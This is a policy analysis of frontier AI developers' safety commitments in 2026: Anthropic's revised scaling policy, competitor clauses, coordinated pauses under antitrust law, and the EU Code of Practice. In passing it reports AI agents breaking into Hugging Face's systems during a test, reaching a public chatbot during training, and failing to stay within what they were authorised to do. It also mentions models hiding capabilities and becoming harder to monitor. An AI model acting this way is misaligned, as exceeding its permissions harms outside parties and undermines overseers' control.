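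If an employee reports a breach, Anthropic promises to investigate and correct it, and to protect the employee from retaliation. It must tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it may tell the public. About once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

A developer can change its own voluntary framework, whereas a manufacturer that misses a certification requirement has to persuade the authority to change it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, a delay that hardly matters (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing plausibly that a short deadline led to rushed and poorer tests.

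### Anthropic gives up its unconditional pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, separates the measures Anthropic expects to take in any case from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not.

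Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, provided the model crosses the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

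The first promise will rarely apply if the leading companies stay close together. The second lapses if a single competitor is careless or simply secretive. If there are four competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of establishing that each one's precautions are strong, it has only a 41% chance of doing so for all four.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. A developer that paused alone would be in the same position as the firm that assures alone in the two-firm example.

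The argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe depends on the assumption that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it. That may be true, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that every laboratory can believe this of itself and keep going for that reason. In Gan's model, where the laboratories are equally dangerous, a laboratory that holds back alone still lowers the risk. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to choose.

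Defenders of the change note that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including when other developers did not make similar commitments. Critics answer that the old text set out when the company would pause and read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have made the pause depend on other developers from the start if that was what it meant. The critics are right about how most readers would have understood the pledge, but Anthropic's right to revise it always made it less firm than it sounded.

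Anthropic's other reason is more persuasive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. The decision may well have been correct, but a company should not have to make such a close judgement about itself when one answer could stop its business. Giving the judgement to someone else would also have removed that incentive and allowed Anthropic to keep the pledge.

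### The competitor clauses

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own provision, which says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics objected immediately, Fortune (2025) reported. Such a provision is a marginal-risk clause because it compares the danger a model adds with the danger rivals' models already pose.

Anthropic's version allows the company to go ahead despite high risk across the industry if its own systems add relatively little to that risk. It does not name a rival's release as the trigger. The table compares the conditions.

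| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **When it applies** | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument |
| **Proof** | OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed | Anthropic must set out what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards |
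| **Public notice** | OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment | The comparison goes into a Risk Report, whose public version may have redactions |
| **Limit on risk** | The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risk |
| **Floor** | Safeguards must stay "at a level more protective" | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse must stay at least as robust |

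OpenAI presumably means more protective than the rival's safeguards, so its minimum standard falls if those safeguards get worse. Anthropic's minimum standard does not depend on rivals, but it covers only part of the danger, and the board can change it. Anthropic also requires the board and the trust to explicitly approve a Risk Report if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision. This is a useful check on the chief executive, although both bodies are part of the company's own governance.

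OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the framework's competitor clause may be changed or removed. A separate OpenAI document (2026) covers compliance with California's law and the EU's code of practice. Under the EU code, the European AI Office may judge such clauses for itself.

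### How two developers can lower each other's safeguards

Suppose developers A and B both have safeguards that score 80 on an invented 100-point scale, and each may lower its own to match a less careful rival. A cannot see B's internal monitoring and sees mainly the failures that users report, so it underestimates B's safeguards by 5 points and lowers its own to 75. B makes the same mistake about A and lowers its own to 70. After ten adjustments in total, one of them is at 30, although neither meant to undercut the other.

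A requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows the decline. If each developer stays 2 points above its estimate of the other, each adjustment lowers the score by 3 points instead of 5, and after ten adjustments the score is 50. The decline stops only if the margin is at least as large as the error in the estimate. Proof therefore matters more than the promise to be slightly better, because an outside evaluator with access to both companies could reduce that error to almost nothing.

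OpenAI would have trouble supplying that proof today. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Without knowing that, it can hardly confirm rigorously that a rival's standards are worse.

If developer A gives public notice that it has cut its safeguards in response to developer B, B has a chance to show that A has misjudged it. But a third developer also learns of the cut and may then do the same. Notice helps most if A must announce the change some time before making it, so that others can challenge the evidence.

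Notice and proof don't help if A really does cut its safeguards to 40, because B may then go down to 42 and still be the more protective of the two. A fixed floor of 70 would stop B at 70, however low A went. But B would then carry a burden that A avoids, so a developer has little reason to set a high floor for itself unless its rivals have the same one.

The condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk is weaker than it looks if a developer applies it to one small step at a time. Ten cuts of 3 points may each seem harmless but add up to 30 points. The FAA's changed-product process had the same weakness with the 737 MAX. A developer should therefore measure each cut from the original level of safeguards.

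Marginal risk can also mislead when no developer has reduced its safeguards. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1% without developer A's or developer B's model, 3% with one of them on the market and 3.2% with both. A can truthfully state that its model adds only 0.2 percentage points because B's is already available, and B can state the same about its own. Together the models add 2.2 points, but the companies' figures total only 0.4. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Readers would then at least learn of the 1.8 points missing from the companies' figures, though the policy would not necessarily stop the release.

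### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed their own development in 2026, so competition does not always wear safeguards down. OpenAI did so first. In July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists that incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level among the reasons for OpenAI's new precautions. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

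Part of the cost will continue. The monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs increases their use of computing power by roughly 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On the same hardware, a ten-week run would take about twelve weeks, so a rival without such monitoring would save two weeks. But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, so some of this is spending it had put off.

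In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI says this pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

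No incident prompted Anthropic's main step. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He called the delay proactive and said he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees will also move to safety work.

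Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in a six-week delay. Google meanwhile released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei's plan. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, were up about 8% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is only weak evidence that investors were not worried.

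These steps are evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a burden its rivals avoid, since neither company made its pause conditional on another's doing the same. They also fit Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms may hold back when they believe the danger is great. Amodei also thinks that good practices spread through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has a company to promote, but it describes a real way competition can raise standards.

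The pauses are weaker evidence that restraint will last. OpenAI paused after its models had escaped its control, when a release might have led to lawsuits and driven customers away, so slowing down was partly in its own interest. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident forced it, though the company was also asking Congress for rules at the time and gained credibility by going first. Each company decided for itself how long to wait and what would count as enough progress. A longer pause would be a harder test of restraint, especially if a rival took the lead during it.

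### Amodei's plan and Altman's pledge

In September, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved group of agents might do with greater capabilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He asked for enough time for developers to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm it, not for a halt.

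Under his plan, each company would first admit evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, and give them the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, including during training, and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China.

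Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, and agreeing that everyone should slow down does not constrain a company until someone sets a limit.

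Embedded evaluators could address the problem in the example of A and B by telling each developer whether the other's safeguards had really weakened, but only if they could publish their findings or report them to a common body. An evaluator who reports only to the company helps its managers, but its rivals still don't know whether its safeguards have weakened.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when it made the proposal. A leader does gain from limits that preserve its lead, which is a good reason for someone else to set them, but does not show that they are unnecessary.

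### What competition law allows

Companies that agree to slow down together may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they condemn some agreements without considering any justification, and the standard example is an agreement between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has that form because competitors would agree not to develop or release products.

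The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and the others then pause work on similar models. Felstead compares several versions:

| Design | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, because rivals can continue |
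| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output | Greater |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High | Greatest, if they can verify it |

The features that would make a pause reliable, such as notifying other developers and punishing those who break it, are also evidence of an agreement. Anthropic's promise to match the precautions of careful competitors is probably legally safer because the company adopted it alone, but it is also much easier to abandon.

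Even a court that agreed to weigh a safety argument might find the agreement unlawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. AI companies could reply that their case involves possible catastrophes that would mostly harm people outside the market. A court might accept this, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal promises of leniency.

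Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue new guidance explaining when they would weigh the benefits of a safety agreement. By June 2026, the two agencies had already opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. He considers a statute cleaner, because if Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a specified capability, companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, since they could use it to cover ordinary collusion.

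Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to start setting standards together now, because legislation is slow. Competition lawyers would probably accept common test methods, but they would worry about a shared limit on the speed of progress.

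### What the companies had done by December 2026

Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord recommends similar steps to other companies. OpenAI's progress on its matching pledge is less clear.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap is a fair measure of how much more a company may be willing to do if its rivals must do it too. He also argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, though Anthropic withdrew its own pause pledge in February.

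Dario Amodei's proposals for legislation have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers let incumbents shut out newcomers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to go further and has proposed, with Senator Bernie Sanders, a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

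Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal within hours of Amodei's. They want common standards so that companies that take more precautions are not at a disadvantage. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. They favour measuring capability by perplexity (how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other tests.

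Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a binding limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them with internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

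## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their own safety frameworks but not the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has placed duties on every developer that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Such models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil these duties. Competitors therefore face the same law, but each decides whether to follow the Code, and those that do still choose how much risk to accept.

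### The Act and the Code

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of all general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training content, and document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on their models (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

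The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it. A fixed threshold is easy to check and applies equally to every competitor, but it is based on the size of a training run rather than the danger of the resulting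 model. If it covers many models well behind the frontier, smaller developers will pay for assurance their products may not need.

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no legally binding obligations. The Commission can therefore fine a developer for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone.

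### What a developer gets for signing

If a developer signs the Code, the European Commission focuses on checking whether the developer follows it. A developer that doesn't sign must report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis that compares the developer's measures with the Code's. A developer that rejects the Code may therefore still have to measure itself against it, and may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

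The AI Office also promised that if a company had not implemented everything immediately after signing, the office would assume good faith and help it catch up.

A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would lose the simpler treatment and still have to obey the Act. It would therefore gain less by withdrawing than Anthropic gained by dropping its pause pledge. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each new version. A stricter version would bind only the companies that accepted it, so the office has a reason not to ask for too much.

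### From framework to incident report

A signatory training a model above the compute threshold must notify the Commission. Its management must approve a safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office receives the full text within five business days. The framework describes the signatory's risk levels, the safeguards for each level, and when the signatory expects to reach the next one. It also sets points during training for quick tests. The signatory must reassess the framework at least once a year after launch and explain every change.

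The framework must also state who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A large developer can meet the monitoring requirement by appointing an executive who does not also run research or product development. Boeing's delegated engineers were not separated in this way from the people who wanted the 737 MAX finished on time, but the AI executive would still be a company employee.

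The developer then identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

It must look for others too, and write scenarios of how each might come about.

For evaluations, testers need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and they must try at least as hard as a real attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities. They must also reduce the chance that the model hides what it can do. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. A developer with a rival about to launch might otherwise cut those four weeks to one.

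Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators, as a shipowner chooses a classification society, but they must not depend on the developer financially. This would probably rule out a firm that earns most of its income from one developer.

The developer compares the results with its risk levels, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It may also have to restrict the model or keep it off the market. This commitment covers development and internal use as well as sales.

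The developer records the reasoning and results in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples. The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The developer normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

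After launch, the developer monitors how the model behaves and gives independent evaluators free access. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the developer must send a first report by a fixed deadline.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
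| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. A company that monitors its models poorly may therefore have longer to report than one that monitors them closely. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

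### Which competitors have signed

The Commission's list of 9 September 2026 names 21 companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

| Developer | Chapters signed | How it must show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | All three | Can rely on the Code |
| xAI | Safety and security | Can rely on the Code for safety, but needs other means for transparency and copyright |
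| Meta | None | Other means |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other large Chinese developers | None | Other means, for the models they place on the EU market |

In August 2025 the Commission had announced 26 signatories, according to Kroet (2025). The list is now shorter, but Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign and are still on it, so the drop does not show a retreat by the leading companies.

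xAI has made the same safety commitments as Anthropic and OpenAI, so Meta is the main American exception. The absence of Chinese developers matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because an order to withdraw such a model cannot remove the copies people already have.

### Is it cheaper not to sign?

The Act's duties are the same for everyone, and the Commission's stated policy makes it harder for companies that have not signed the Code to prove compliance. But those companies may also be able to do less. Signatories have agreed to a particular set of external evaluations, reports and deadlines, while Meta, which did not sign, can argue that a cheaper method also satisfies Article 55.

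Suppose following the Code costs 10 million euros a year. A developer outside it spends 6 million on its own programme and 1 million on a gap analysis, plus half a million to answer each additional request from the AI Office. Staying outside is cheaper if the office sends fewer than six such requests a year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the comparison depends on how actively the office uses its powers.

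The first requests give mixed evidence. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Staying out of talks with the office therefore did attract attention, at least on transparency and copyright.

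OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code, are the only companies publicly known to have received follow-up questions on safety. The questions followed serious incidents with their models, so the companies were not singled out for signing. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind and Meta. There is no public sign that Meta, which did not sign the Code, has had to supply more safety evidence than a signatory, though the Commission has not published the full list of recipients and may have asked Meta for more. The heavier safety burden on non-signatories is stated policy, but for now nobody outside the AI Office can confirm that it is applied.

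### Where developers set their own standard

Two signatories can run the same test, get the same result and reach different decisions, because each defines its own risk levels. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 10% to 25%. Developer A requires stronger safeguards once that chance reaches 20%, and developer B once it reaches 35%. Only A must pay for stronger safeguards, even if B adds a safety margin of 5 points. Both can comply with the Code if they justify their levels.

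B must defend its choice to the AI Office, which sees the full framework and can compare it with A's. But unlike an airworthiness standard, the Code sets no limit for the office to apply.

Other parts of the Code give developers a reason to keep up with each other. Many measures must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among developers. If several companies adopt a better way to detect hidden abilities, a signatory that keeps using an old test will find that test harder to defend. A competitor's improvement can therefore raise the standard for all signatories, though not directly for Meta, which has not signed.

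A developer can also skip outside evaluations and some of the reporting by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant capability tests, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This is sensible for a smaller version of a model that the company has already assessed, since repeating the full assessment would add cost without adding much evidence.

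The conditions on reference models limit how far a developer can use this concept to copy a careless rival. A reference model released after the Code must have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it will rarely have if the model is a competitor's and closed. Models released before the Code can serve as references without that assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. The most advanced models of late 2026 are much more capable than these older models, so this exception mainly helps developers of weaker models.

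The Code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and it does not clearly stop them from using each new model as the reference for the next. Small gains can therefore add up, as small cuts to safeguards can. The AI Office should ask developers to compare each model with the last one that outsiders tested.

A competitor's release can directly narrow a signatory's commitments. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little from such a model. But if a Chinese developer releases a strong model for download, signatories can stop applying the security commitment to their weaker models. Article 55 still requires adequate security for those models.

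### Marginal-risk clauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve some right to consider competitors' behaviour when they set their own safeguards. The Code contains no such marginal-risk clause, but it does not expressly forbid the reasoning. A developer must judge the risks "stemming from the model", and could argue that a danger its rivals have already created does not stem from its own model.

The AI Office chairs a taskforce for signatories, which held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the office emphasised there that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This statement does not bind a court, but it gives developers an indication of how the office, which would start any case, will act.

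If several developers released poorly safeguarded high-risk systems every few months, the circumstances would hardly be "exceptional", and OpenAI would be unable to use its clause when its competitive disadvantage was greatest. The office would then face heavy pressure to interpret the word more generously. It would help to settle in advance what evidence a developer must produce and how far its safeguards may fall.

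The AI Office is also well placed to correct the mistaken estimates that led developers A and B to lower their safeguards in the earlier example. It receives unredacted reports from both, apart from anything national security law requires them to remove. It could reject A's claim that B had become careless without revealing B's confidential information to A. It would know less about Meta or a Chinese developer, so claims about them would be harder to test.

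### Powers and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can fine developers up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

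For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million. If the developer could save 30 million by testing less, even the maximum fine would make that unprofitable only if the chance of paying it exceeded 5%. For a company with a turnover below 500 million, the 15 million ceiling is more than 3% of turnover, so the largest possible fine is proportionally heavier for small developers.

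Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He considers an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven a bigger risk than a fine. Such an order resembles a condition of sale, but the Commission can issue it only after finding a problem.

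The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for people who work with model developers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain if they suspect that its developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. The general complaints tool does not cover those articles. A rival that suspects a developer of cutting its testing therefore has no dedicated channel unless it also builds on that developer's model, but it could still write to the Commission.

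### The first information requests

Accounts disagree about when the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mondaq gives 29 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 24 August is more likely, because Mätzler works with the developers concerned and 29 August was a Saturday. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

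Besides the copyright requests to more than 30 companies, the office asked about the security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after launch. Virkkunen confirmed that these safety questions went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, but the Commission did not name the developers at first. Mätzler adds that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is a milder form than the formal decision the Commission can also use to request information.

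On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the report and quotes Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so Euronews may have been reporting on the same letters. Punto Informatico, however, says the requests followed a meeting with scientific experts on 9 October.

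On Friday 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents. Virkkunen told journalists this in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had answered the earlier requests, and the office was analysing their replies. The new questions covered how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

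Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, an honest incident report can still be incomplete, and the AI Office needs some way to investigate independently.

Some news reports described the requests as an investigation. In November, however, Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step, which suggests that the Commission had not formally opened one. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported no finding of a breach and no sanction as of October. By early December the Commission had announced no fines or corrective orders against developers under the general-purpose model rules.

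Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and an early fine based on weak evidence might not survive in court. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy organisation, thinks the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), she says the AI Office should focus on the few developers of the most capable models.

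Uuk also describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. That would require staff, and in 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people.

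However, the Commission faces political pressure not to penalise American companies. After it announced an 890 million euro fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. Canada faced a similar threat over the Gulfstream jets. If the Commission hesitates to penalise American developers, it could end up enforcing the same rule more strictly against European ones, whose governments are less able to retaliate.

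### Does the Act apply when a model escapes from a test?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic's models also reached outside systems during the company's tests. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think it does not cover these incidents.

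A Commission official answered that the office will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This interpretation has practical appeal because, under the lawyers' view, a developer would have fewer duties for a dangerous model that got out by accident than for the same model on sale. But no court has ruled on the Commission's view, and a court would have to find support for it in the text of the Act.

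The Code covers more than the Act does as the lawyers read it. Signatories have promised to assess risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted a duty that Meta, which did not sign, could lawfully decline. In that case, the AI Office also could not fine signatories for breaking the promise, so they would be at a disadvantage only as long as they chose to keep the promise.

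### What the common rules leave out

A developer can gain from a model without selling it, by using it to write code or to help build its successor. Under the Code, a signatory must consider the risks of using the model internally, and its Model Report must describe how it has used the model to develop other models. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market. A developer that used its best model only internally for a year could get ahead of its rivals without sending the AI Office a report on it.

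Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025). This favours companies that already had products, since a newcomer that launched in September 2025 had to comply at once. The effect on frontier safety is probably small because developers replace their leading models so quickly. But Clifford Chance also asks whether an old model keeps the later deadline if its developer continues to develop it. If it does, a company could gain by updating an old model instead of launching a new one, much as Boeing did with the 737.

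The Act also does not stop a developer from launching elsewhere first. Suppose a model would earn 100 million euros a week worldwide, including 20 million in the EU, and preparing it for the European market takes four more weeks. The developer forgoes 80 million euros in European sales either way, but releasing the model everywhere else immediately earns it 320 million that it would lose by delaying the whole launch. European users would be protected from the untested model for those weeks, but a more careful competitor would still lose customers in the rest of the world.

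Even in the EU, a developer doesn't need an authority's approval before selling a model, whereas an airliner needs a type certificate first. Commission officials can ask questions before a launch, and a developer that expects trouble has a reason to answer, but the launch goes ahead if the officials do nothing. With the permitted delay of 15 business days, a model may have been on sale for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full report. A later order can stop further sales, but competitors will already have lost customers.

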